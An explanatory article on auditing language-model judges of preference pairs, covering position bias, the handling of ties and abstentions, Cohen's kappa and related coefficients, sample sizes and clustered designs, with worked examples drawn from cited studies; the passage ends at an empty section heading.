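# Using an outside model to judge preference pairs: agreement audits, ties and the limits of model-made ground truth

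## What is a preference pair, and what does an outside judge do with it?

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one or for a tie. AI developers use such pairs to train and rank language models, the systems behind chatbots. People can label the pairs, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model, called a judge. The quality of the judge's labels is uncertain. A common check is to see whether an outside model, one that had no part in making the pairs, picks the same winners.

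*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of a pair. After a question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, the user asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which was not tuned for conversation, answered with three lines that mostly repeat that the money supply increases. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA tuned on conversations, discussed interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as judge, chose Vicuna's answer, and few readers would disagree. But the label only compares the two answers, so the preferred one can still contain errors. Vicuna's answer wrongly states that bond purchases push mortgage rates up, and GPT-4 still called it "relevant and accurate".

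*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) writes a preference pair as (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. Developers use a set of these pairs in one of three ways.

Preference pairs can be used to train a reward model, which outputs a single score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. The usual training loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If the label is mistakenly reversed, the same scores give a loss of about 2.13 and training pushes them strongly in the wrong direction, which is worse than having no label for the pair. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to write responses that score well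 under the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly, without a reward model, so that y⁺ becomes more probable relative to y⁻ than it is under a fixed reference copy of the model.

Preference pairs can also be used to compare two systems without any training. Evaluators collect a response from each system to the same prompts, label the pairs and count each system's wins.

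### How a judge reads a pair

Zheng and colleagues' judge prompt contains the user's question and the two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge must compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore their order, their length and the assistants' names. It writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie.

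Other prompts give the judge a more detailed procedure. In *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026), the "responses" in each pair are products that a shopping search engine returned for a query. The judge must first list the query's hard constraints, such as a budget, then check both products against every constraint, and only then weigh style or quality. For the query "jumpsuit under $100 boho", a $44 jumpsuit beats a $239 one with "bohemian" in its description.

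A judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so careful evaluators ask twice, swapping the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues show this effect with a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and both times it preferred the one that came first as more detailed, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore order. Order has no bearing on which answer is better, so a judge that changes its choice after the swap was wrong at least once. Evaluators can detect this error without knowing the right answer.

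How often swapping the answers changes the verdict depends heavily on the judge and on the pairs. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs and subtracted the changes that occur when the same prompt is simply repeated. For five language models from 2026, at most 6 verdicts in 100 changed beyond that baseline, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges of the 2024 generation. Position bias has therefore nearly disappeared from current language-model judges, but it remains in typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. All eight that they tested had the bias, with up to 24 changed verdicts in 100.

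Close pairs are harder to judge consistently. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries of the same news article, kept to nearly the same length, with no ties allowed. Between 24% and 53% of the choices reversed when the order of the summaries was swapped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. These judges were mostly a generation older than the best in the other study, so the closeness of the summaries probably explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

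These reversals are probably not just noise. If a judge ignores order and picks answer A with probability p at each showing, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals on 55.4% of pairs across four older families of open models, which is more than guessing could produce. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested for noise directly with four small open models. Repeating 100 prompts in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47.

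Shaik and colleagues also had an answer key for their pairs. When a judge made the same choice after the swap, its original verdict matched the key on 60–69% of pairs. When its choice reversed, the match rate was 47–51%, about chance. The second showing therefore separates verdicts that carry some information from those that carry almost none, but roughly a third of the consistent verdicts were still wrong.

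With two showings and the option of a tie, a pair can end in several ways.

| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | choice of A |
| B | B | choice of B |
| A | B | order-inconsistent (first place won twice) |
| B | A | order-inconsistent (second place won twice) |
| tie | tie | declared tie |
| tie | A or B | tie in one order only |
| nothing usable | anything | abstention, unless a rule accepts the other verdict |

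A judge usually abstains because it refuses, the request fails, or the output stops before a verdict. A typed decision model may also abstain by returning exactly 50/50. Some prompts offer "cannot assess" as an option, and *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) treats that answer as a verdict in its own right.

Evaluators disagree on how to handle the lower rows of the table. Zheng and colleagues count an order-inconsistent verdict as a tie. Xue and colleagues count both order-inconsistent verdicts and declared ties as abstentions. Krishnan and colleagues allow no ties, ask three times with the positions rotated, take the majority and drop any output they cannot parse. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 recent papers on model judges and found such handling "almost never reported as a deliberate choice". These choices can change the measured agreement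 considerably.

### The loop, and who stands outside it

Suppose one model writes two answers to each of a thousand prompts, a second model labels the better answer in each pair, and a developer trains a third model on those labels. If the labelling model favours long answers, the trained model will learn to write long answers, and the labelling model will then rate the trained model as greatly improved.

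Real loops often have fewer members than that. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a loop with two. The developers sampled four answers to each prompt from the language model they were training, and a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected responses for DPO. To limit the weakness just described, the developers threw out pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a loop with a single member. A small Gemma model writes eight answers to a moral question, judges all 28 possible pairs in both orders, and is then trained on its own verdicts.

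A loop can label preference pairs without using a judge's verdicts. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) starts with one model in two roles, a Challenger that learns to set hard tasks and a Solver that learns to answer them. It labels the Solver's answer as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver was trained to answer. This keeps the judge from grading itself, but the label is still an assumption about which answer should be better, and someone has to check how often it holds.

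An outside judge is a model that did not write the responses or label them, and is not being trained on them. It usually comes from another developer, because models tend to rate text in the style of their own family more highly. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), for example, a large Qwen model supplied the training signal for a small Qwen model that plays a caregiver. Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic, did the main evaluation, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rescored a sample to check whether the training had merely taught the small model to produce what Qwen models rate highly.

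A judge is "outside" only relative to a particular process, such as training a model or labeling a benchmark. Xue and colleagues trained their product-ranking model on labels from a Qwen and a Gemma model and kept DeepSeek-V4-Pro out of the training labels. But DeepSeek then helped label the benchmark, so it was not an outside judge for auditing that benchmark, and they used Claude Opus 5 instead. Being outside the process also doesn't make a judge reliable. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a small Microsoft model unrelated to any of the twelve systems under test, and calls it a "cross-model" judge rather than an independent one. Where this model and the earlier judge disagree, either may be wrong.

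### Three jobs, three references

People give outside judges three different jobs, and the verdicts look identical in all of them.

An audit uses the judge's verdicts to test existing labels. Claude Opus 5 judged 45 pairs from the benchmark of Xue and colleagues without seeing the labels, and its verdicts matched the labels on 43. On both of the other pairs, only one of the three labelling models had picked a winner. One of those pairs compared a red silk scarf with a tartan one for the query "christmas scarf".

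The judge can also score a trained system, in which case the responses are new and there are no labels to check. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether written instructions distilled from 20 preference pairs could beat DPO training on about a thousand. They had GLM-5.1, a model unrelated to the others in the experiment, compare the two systems' answers, and they counted wins. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to choose pairs for DPO, also uses one model to label the training pairs and a separate one for evaluation.

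The most ambitious job is to stand in for ground truth, so that the judge's verdicts become the answer key and whatever disagrees with them counts as an error. The 10,511 pairs in the benchmark of Xue and colleagues work this way: a ranking model is "accurate" if it picks the products that the panel of models picked. Others stop short of this on purpose. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares labels made by a rule with a judge's labels and finds that 350 of 443 match, after setting aside 22 ties. Its judge serves as a comparator and explicitly not as ground truth. The 93 mismatches are therefore disagreements, and could be mistakes on either side. (This judge was not an outsider either, since the same language model had supplied the attributes that the rule worked from.)

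A judge must itself be checked against a reference, which can be another model's labels, as in the 45-pair audit. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, states that its figures for agreement among judges are "model-model agreement" and not agreement with human annotators.

The reference can be people's labels. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out votes where either GPT-4 or the person chose a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. *AURA* (2026) treats auditing as estimating whether a judge's choice agrees with human judgment. Because the reference can differ, two papers that both report an "audit" can have measured different things.

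The label can also come from a checkable answer, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In another part of their benchmark, Xue and colleagues use a program to check whether a product's price is within the stated budget. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) takes its labels from replays of the strategy game Freeciv, and GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the same pairs, agreed with the replay outcome on 67.8% of them. Most preferences, including the one about the scarves, have no checkable answer.

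An arithmetic problem from Zheng and colleagues shows how much the references can differ. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One answer gives the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 chose $295 and called it correct, after adding 100, 90 and 90 and getting 295. The total is $280, which GPT-4 got right when asked without seeing the two answers. A second judge misled in the same way would have agreed with GPT-4. A person might also have picked $295 because it is closer to the right total, and only the arithmetic shows that both answers are wrong.

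An outside judge agreed with other models in 43 of 45 cases. Xue and colleagues call this a consistency check and "not human validation", and leave open whether their panel's judgments reflect what shoppers want. What does a match show when the reference is another model, a group of people, or a fact that anyone can check?

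## How is an agreement audit run and scored?

The auditor takes a sample of labelled pairs, asks the outside model to judge each one, and counts how often its verdict matches the label. The procedure is the same whether the labels come from a model, from people or from a checkable answer, but the meaning of the count depends on the source. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses "validity" for a rater's agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" for agreement between two raters when no gold standard exists. Under these definitions, an outside model's agreement with another model's labels shows reliability but not validity.

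### Drawing the sample

The sample has to come from the labels that the result is meant to describe. A simple random sample will do, but auditors often know beforehand which labels are weakest and want to look at those more closely. They can then stratify the sample by dividing the labels into groups, taking a set number from each, and weighting each group's result by its true share of the labels when computing the overall figure.

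*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 12,726 product labels at Amazon, each stating whether a product's description supports a claim such as "colour: silver". The sampling works the same way for preference pairs. A panel of 21 judge configurations (seven models with three prompts each) voted on every label. In 1,416 cases the vote contradicted the label, and an expert decided. The other 11,310 labels passed without review, so an expert checked a sample of 400, with 100 on which the panel was unanimous and 300 on which it had split. The expert overturned 12 labels, all from the split group. That is 3.0% of the sample, but split votes made up 75% of the sample and only about 59% of the accepted labels. Weighting for this difference gives an estimated error rate of 2.37% among the accepted labels.

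Checking some of the agreements matters as much as checking the disagreements. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, people adjudicated 174 answers that the two judges had marked differently and 64 that they had marked alike. Since exactly one judge had to be correct on each of the 174, a mistake that both judges made could only turn up among the 64.

How a sample is chosen can also narrow what the result covers. *Contextual Candour* (2026), a study of how much sensitive information a model should disclose to different users, validated a judge by having people compare 30 pairs of responses. It included a pair only if an automatic check had found no leak in either response, so the agreement figure applies only to pairs of that kind.

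### Collecting the verdicts

The judge should see the prompt and the two responses, and nothing that hints at the label. For example, ShopRank-Bench, the shopping benchmark of Xue and colleagues, stores the preferred product's text in a field named "pos", for positive, so pasting a whole record into the judge's prompt would reveal the label. Human annotators shouldn't see such hints either. Those in *Contextual Candour* saw neither the judge's verdicts nor which method had produced each response.

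The auditor then decides at random, separately for each pair, which response comes first. RewardBench, a widely used test set for judges and reward models, originally listed the correct response first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first response would have scored 100%. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) shuffled the positions before testing 21 judges on it.

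Asking in both orders is better still, because it exposes verdicts that change with the order. Repeating the question in the same order is no substitute, because a judge can show the same position bias every time. Qwen 3 8B, one of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, gave almost identical verdicts from run to run, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. Yet its share of first-position choices was 19 percentage points away from one half.

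Before collecting any verdicts, the auditor also has to decide what counts as a tie or an abstention, and whether to drop such pairs, merge them with another label or keep them as a third label. These choices give different figures, and anyone who has already seen the figures will be tempted to pick the best one. Writing the rule down in advance helps, though it can't cover every case. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* registered a decision rule that allowed for only one way of using the judge's verdicts. There turned out to be two, and a reversal in the ranking of models appeared under only one of them.

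Pairs of identical responses are also useful in an audit. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) counts any verdict other than a tie on such a pair as an invented preference. It treats this separately from whether the judge returns usable verdicts and whether it picks the right response when one is known to be better. The test only makes sense if the judge may declare a tie. If it must choose, the auditor learns only which position it defaults to.

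### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose an audit has 100 pairs and no ties. The auditor randomised the positions, and the reference happens to favour each position 50 times.

| | Reference chose A | Reference chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Judge chose B | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on the diagonal, which is (45 + 35)/100, or 80%. Without ties, exact agreement and directional agreement are equal.

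A judge that tossed a coin would also match the reference on about half of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

The numerator is how much the judge's agreement with the reference exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. The auditor calculates pₑ by assuming that the judge and the reference keep their overall rates of choosing A and B but choose independently of each other. Here the judge chooses A 60% of the time and the reference 50%, so they would both choose A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and both choose B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6.

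The judge's leaning towards A made no difference to that 50%. If the judge chooses A at any rate r and the reference chooses it half the time, chance agreement is r/2 + (1 − r)/2, which is always one half. Kappa then simplifies to

κ = 2p − 1.

In an audit with randomised positions and no ties, kappa adds no information to raw agreement. It only rescales the agreement rate so that a coin toss scores 0 instead of 50%. This still helps a reader who sees "80% agreement" and forgets that chance alone would give 50%.

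Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows which way the judge and the reference disagree. In 15 of the table's 20 mismatches, the judge chose A and the reference chose B, so this judge probably favours the first position. If the mismatches had split evenly, both figures would have been exactly the same. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the table of counts for this reason. Anyone can compute the coefficients from the counts, but not the other way round. When ties and abstentions are possible, the table needs rows and columns for them too.

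### How the coding of the labels can ruin kappa

Preference data often labels the two responses "chosen" and "rejected" instead of A and B. Suppose the auditor keeps those labels and records whether the judge picked the chosen response in each pair. The judge's verdicts and the 80% agreement are unchanged, but the reference is now "chosen" on every pair. A judge that picked "chosen" at random 80% of the time would also agree with this reference on 80% of pairs, on average. Chance agreement therefore equals raw agreement, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.

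The same thing happens at 60% or 99%. At 100% the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. A kappa near zero on data of this kind is therefore an artefact of how the data is recorded.

Norman and colleagues predicted kappas of at most 0.05 for every judge because of RewardBench's original layout. With the positions randomised, the kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 95.6% raw agreement (p) and a kappa of 0.898, close to the 0.912 given by 2p − 1.

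Milder imbalances cause less trouble. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and classified each as fit for breeding or not. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), 52 of them "yes" and one "no". Two raters who say yes that often would agree on 86% by chance, so kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

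The 0.18 is partly a quirk of the formula. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and instead reports raw agreement with Gwet's AC1 and the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). PABAK is 2p − 1, which is also the value of kappa when positions are random. But the low kappa for the dogs also reflected real disagreement about which eyes to reject. One specialist rejected two and the other rejected seven, with only one in common. For a breeder deciding which dogs to exclude, that matters more than the 88% agreement.

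### Two judges with the same agreement and different kappas

The coding problem can be harder to spot when the labels name two systems. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a language model to write research plans. For each of 100 research goals in machine learning, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the same model before training. Several language models also judged the plans, and the researchers compared the models' overall preferences with the experts' majority vote.

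GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the majority on nearly the same share of goals, 75.3% and 73.9%, but GPT-5-Thinking's kappa was 0.44 and Gemini-2.5-Pro's was 0.27.

The two labels here were "trained model" and "initial model". The experts preferred the trained model in 70% of their annotations. On the full set of 685 test goals, Gemini preferred it 80% of the time and GPT-5-Thinking 62%. If these rates roughly hold for the audited goals, chance agreement with the experts is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% for Gemini and about 55% for GPT-5-Thinking. The kappas calculated from these chance rates are 0.31 for Gemini and 0.45 for GPT-5-Thinking, close to the reported values. Gemini has a lower kappa mainly because it preferred the trained model more often.

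If the researchers had coded the same verdicts by randomised position, the kappas would have been about 0.51 and 0.48. Both codings are valid, but position coding tests whether the judge agrees with the experts more often than a coin flip would, while system-name coding tests whether its verdicts carry information beyond which system usually wins. The second test is harder, and it is the relevant one for a judge that may have learned to recognise the trained model's style. A judge that picked the trained model every time would match the experts on roughly 70% of goals, which gives a kappa of about 0.4 under position coding but 0 under system-name coding.

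The sample is too small to show that GPT-5-Thinking is the better judge. Goel and colleagues give margins of about 9 percentage points on the agreement rates and about 0.2 on the kappas, so the two ranges overlap a lot. When they compare the judges with one another, they note that the trained models win most comparisons, which inflates raw agreement.

### Kappa and raw agreement on different pairs

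A gap between raw agreement and kappa can have causes other than chance. Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human-judged conversations from Zheng and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (A, B and tie).

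Chance agreement explains only about 8 of the 34 points between raw agreement and kappa. With 84.9% agreement and chance at one third, kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77. The rest of the gap almost certainly comes from ties. Norman and colleagues' raw agreement leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, while their kappa seems to include those pairs, and the judges evidently did poorly on them. They are right that an "85% agreement" on MT-Bench overstates how well the judge does, but most of the overstatement comes from the missing pairs. Raw agreement and kappa can be compared only if both cover the same pairs.

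Their results also show that a judge's agreement on one set of pairs predicts little about its agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness.

### Five coefficients that are one number

Some papers report several correlation coefficients together, apparently as independent evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that five common ones are identical on binary data: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

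Write the four cells of the table as a (both chose A), b (only the judge chose A), c (only the reference chose A) and d (both chose B), and code A as 1 and B as 0. Pearson's formula then reduces to

φ = (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

which is the definition of phi, and also of MCC for two classes. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks. With only two values, all the zeros share one average rank and all the ones share another, so ranking merely shifts and stretches the scale, and a correlation ignores that.

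Kendall's tau-b compares every item with every other item and counts how often the judge and the reference put the two items in the same order. They can agree on an order only if one item is in cell a and the other is in cell d, which gives ad combinations. They disagree in bc combinations. Tau-b corrects for the many tied combinations, and its denominator is the same square root.

In the example with 100 pairs, all five equal (45 × 35 − 15 × 5)/√(60 × 40 × 50 × 50), or 0.61. A paper that listed all five would look well supported, but it would have reported the same result five times.

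Kappa has the same numerator as phi, ad − bc, but its denominator grows when the judge and the reference choose A at different rates. Kappa is therefore never further from zero than phi, and when they aren't both zero, the two are equal only if the rates match. In the example, the judge chose A 60 times and the reference 50 times, and kappa is 0.60 against phi's 0.61. If the reference is constant, as with "chosen" and "rejected", the square root is zero and all five coefficients are undefined. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend marking such cases as not available and reporting the counts, instead of quietly dropping the cases or entering a zero.

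The equivalence holds only for two labels. As soon as ties form a third label, Pearson, Spearman and Kendall can all give different answers.

### The ShopRank-Bench audit

To label ShopRank-Bench, Xue and colleagues had their panel of three judges (a Qwen, a Gemma and a DeepSeek model) compare 23,000 pairs of adjacent products in the search results. Adjacent results are hard to tell apart, and on 12,350 pairs none of the judges made a consistent choice. They discarded these pairs, which they call unanimous ties, and another 139 on which judges had picked different products.

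A conflict requires at least two judges to make a choice, which happened on only 6,427 pairs. Of those, 139 were conflicts, a low rate of 2.2%.

This left 10,511 pairs, 45.7% of the total, which Xue and colleagues sorted into tiers by how many judges had chosen the winner. They then drew 15 pairs from each tier, randomised the order of the products in each pair, and had Claude Opus 5 judge them. Claude committed to all 45 verdicts before any labels were revealed.

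| Tier | Judges behind the label | Pairs | Share of benchmark | Matches with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3 | 1,843 | 17.5% | 15 of 15 |
| Silver | 2 | 4,445 | 42.3% | 15 of 15 |
| Bronze | 1 | 4,223 | 40.2% | 13 of 15 |

The total is 43 of 45, or 95.6%. Since the order was random, kappa should be about 2 × 0.956 − 1 = 0.91. Simple habits can't explain agreement this high. Always picking the cheaper product would match 58.7% of the labels on pairs with different prices, and always picking the longer description would match 53.3% of the labels in the whole benchmark.

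The 95.6% figure weights the tiers equally, although they differ in size in the benchmark. Weighting each tier by its share of the benchmark gives 0.175 × 100% + 0.423 × 100% + 0.402 × 86.7%, or about 94.6%. The correction is small because Claude disagreed with so few labels. It would have been larger if agreement on the bronze tier had been much lower, since bronze makes up a third of the sample but 40% of the benchmark.

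The small sample is a bigger problem. The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 89.5% to 101.6%, but agreement can't exceed 100%. Xue and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, and get 85.2% to 98.8%. By the same method, the bronze tier's 13 of 15 is compatible with a true agreement rate from 62% to 96%. Even the gold tier's perfect score rules out only rates below about 80%.

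The audit also covered only the pairs that survived the filter. Claude never saw the 12,350 ties, so nobody knows whether it would have called them ties too. It might have found clear winners among them, which would mean either that the panel was too cautious or that Claude sees differences where there are none. Claude's agreement with the panel over all 23,000 pairs could be anywhere from about 43%, if it agreed with none of the ties, to about 97%, if it agreed with all of them. The audit tests whether the panel's choices hold up, but it doesn't test the ties, which are more than half of the panel's output.

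The audit is still useful, because a model from a fourth family might have rejected a third of the labels, which would have seriously undermined the benchmark. But a good result can show at most that the labels are not peculiar to one model family. Xue and colleagues stress that the audit is not human validation, and they deny that it estimates label accuracy.

### How many pairs are enough?

The number of pairs needed for a margin of ±E at 95% confidence is roughly

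n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E².

At 80% agreement, this comes to 246 pairs for ±5 points and 683 for ±3.

| Expected agreement | Pairs for ±5 points | Pairs for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 |

The margin of error on kappa is twice the margin on the agreement rate p, because κ = 2p − 1. If an audit measures agreement to within ±5 points, kappa is uncertain by ±0.10.

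The formula is good enough for planning. For reporting the result, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals of this kind when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, and they tend to be too narrow in small samples. The Wilson interval is an easy replacement when the pairs are independent.

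Verdicts on different pairs are often not independent. Suppose an auditor takes five pairs from each prompt, and the judge overlooks a budget stated in one prompt. The judge may then get all five of that prompt's pairs wrong for the same reason, so the five errors are evidence of only one mistake. Pairs can also share an answer. Eight answers to one question make 28 pairs, and each answer appears in seven of them. If the judge badly overrates one answer, up to seven verdicts can be wrong as a result.

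*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for such clusters. If each prompt contributes m pairs, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same prompt, the auditor divides the number of pairs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the sample is worth about half as many independent pairs. With 25 pairs per prompt and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4.

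An audit with five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 has a design effect of 1.8, so the auditor would need 443 pairs, from 89 prompts, to get the precision of 246 independent ones. Taking one pair from each of 246 prompts is usually better, if that many exist.

Nobody knows the correlation before collecting data, and it can be much higher than 0.2. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 responses, 20 for each prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which made the responses equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and answers to questions from the same rule correlate at about 0.9. Correcting for this correlation widens the margin of error from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

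These studies didn't measure preference pairs, and the correlation in an agreement audit may well be lower. A pilot study can estimate it, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that pilots are usually too small to do this precisely, citing a simulation study of pilots for randomised trials.

Once the auditor has the verdicts, a cluster bootstrap can replace the formula. The auditor draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the agreement, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Xue and colleagues do this for the accuracy of their ranking models, because the 10,511 pairs come from only 2,991 queries. It would have made little difference for their 45-pair audit, since a random sample that small rarely includes the same query twice. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that the method produces intervals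 that are too narrow when there are only a handful of prompts.

When two judges assess the same pairs, a difficult prompt lowers the agreement of both, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* notes that, for this reason, applying the design effect when comparing models on shared prompts would correct in the wrong direction. The auditor should compare the two judges prompt by prompt instead of checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

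## What happens to measured agreement when ties and abstentions are dropped?

Dropping ties and abstentions usually raises measured agreement, sometimes by 20 percentage points or more, even though the judge's verdicts stay the same. In most of the dropped pairs, one side picked a winner and the other didn't, which counts as a mismatch when those pairs are included. The remaining set is smaller and usually easier to judge. The size of the increase depends on how many ties there are, and interpreting it requires knowing what caused them.

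### Where ties come from

A tie can mean that the judge found two responses equally good, but several other events end up under the same label.

The prompt allows the judge to declare a tie, and its wording partly determines how often the judge does so. Wording affects how often people declare ties too. Zheng and colleagues gave their human labellers nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, but also asked them to use the tie button sparingly. Labellers who weren't confident could skip up to five questions, so some human abstentions never entered the data. Human ties and GPT-4 ties in that study are therefore not quite equivalent.

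Ties can also come from a rule that records a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, so the number of ties depends on the judge's position bias. Zheng and colleagues measured this bias on pairs of very similar answers, which they made by asking GPT-3.5 each question twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of these pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first on 75% of the pairs, and the rule would record nearly all of those as ties.

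Newer models can have the same problem when the responses are close enough. In *LLMAdBench*, the two responses in a pair differ only in where an advertisement appears. Eight frontier models failed the swap test on 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the most stable one failed on 24.4%. These figures include any variation that would come from repeating the same prompt. Still, a rule that counts inconsistent verdicts as ties would record nearly a third of the comparisons as ties, even though the judges did not call them ties.

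A coarse scale produces ties of another kind. If a judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, two answers that both get an 8 are tied, even if the judge would have preferred one in a direct comparison. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, the judge places each response in one of five ranked categories, from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance. Two responses in the same category tie, however different they are otherwise.

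When several people label a pair, their votes can split evenly. This may mean that they had strong, opposite preferences rather than that they were indifferent. When Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the majority of human votes, they counted each evenly split pair as half a match, whichever answer GPT-4 chose.

Finally, a program may be unable to parse the judge's output. Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as a judge and, depending on the prompt, could not parse 22.5% to 78.8% of its outputs. Many of these clearly stated that one answer was better, but not in the required format. An auditor who counts them as ties misrecords the judge's verdict.

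### One table, four agreement rates

Suppose a person and a judge each label 200 pairs, and both may declare a tie. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 60 | 12 | 18 | 90 |
| Human: B | 12 | 60 | 18 | 90 |
| Human: tie | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 78 | 44 | 200 |

Exact agreement treats the tie as a third label and counts the diagonal, which gives (60 + 60 + 8)/200, or 64%.

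Directional agreement uses only the 144 pairs on which both sides made a choice. They chose the same response on 120 of these, so directional agreement is 83.3%. Coverage is 144/200, or 72%.

An auditor may also want to know how often the judge picks the response the person preferred. The 20 pairs the person called ties have no preferred response, which leaves 180. The judge picked the preferred response on 120 of them, picked the other on 24 and declared a tie on 36. Its score is 66.7% if its ties count as errors, and 76.7% if each gets half credit.

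| Treatment of ties | Pairs counted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ties as a third label (exact) | 200 | 64.0% |
| Drop every pair with a tie (directional) | 144 | 83.3% |
| Drop human ties, count judge ties as errors | 180 | 66.7% |
| Drop human ties, give judge ties half credit | 180 | 76.7% |

All four figures are correct and describe the same 200 pairs of verdicts, so one paper could report only "83% agreement" and another only "64% agreement" from identical data.

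Correcting for chance doesn't remove the difference. With three labels, chance agreement is 0.45 × 0.39 + 0.45 × 0.39 + 0.10 × 0.22, or 37.3%, and kappa is (0.64 − 0.373)/(1 − 0.373) = 0.43. After dropping the ties, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.67. On a common rule of thumb, the same judge's agreement is "moderate" with ties included and "substantial" without them.

### When dropping ties lowers agreement

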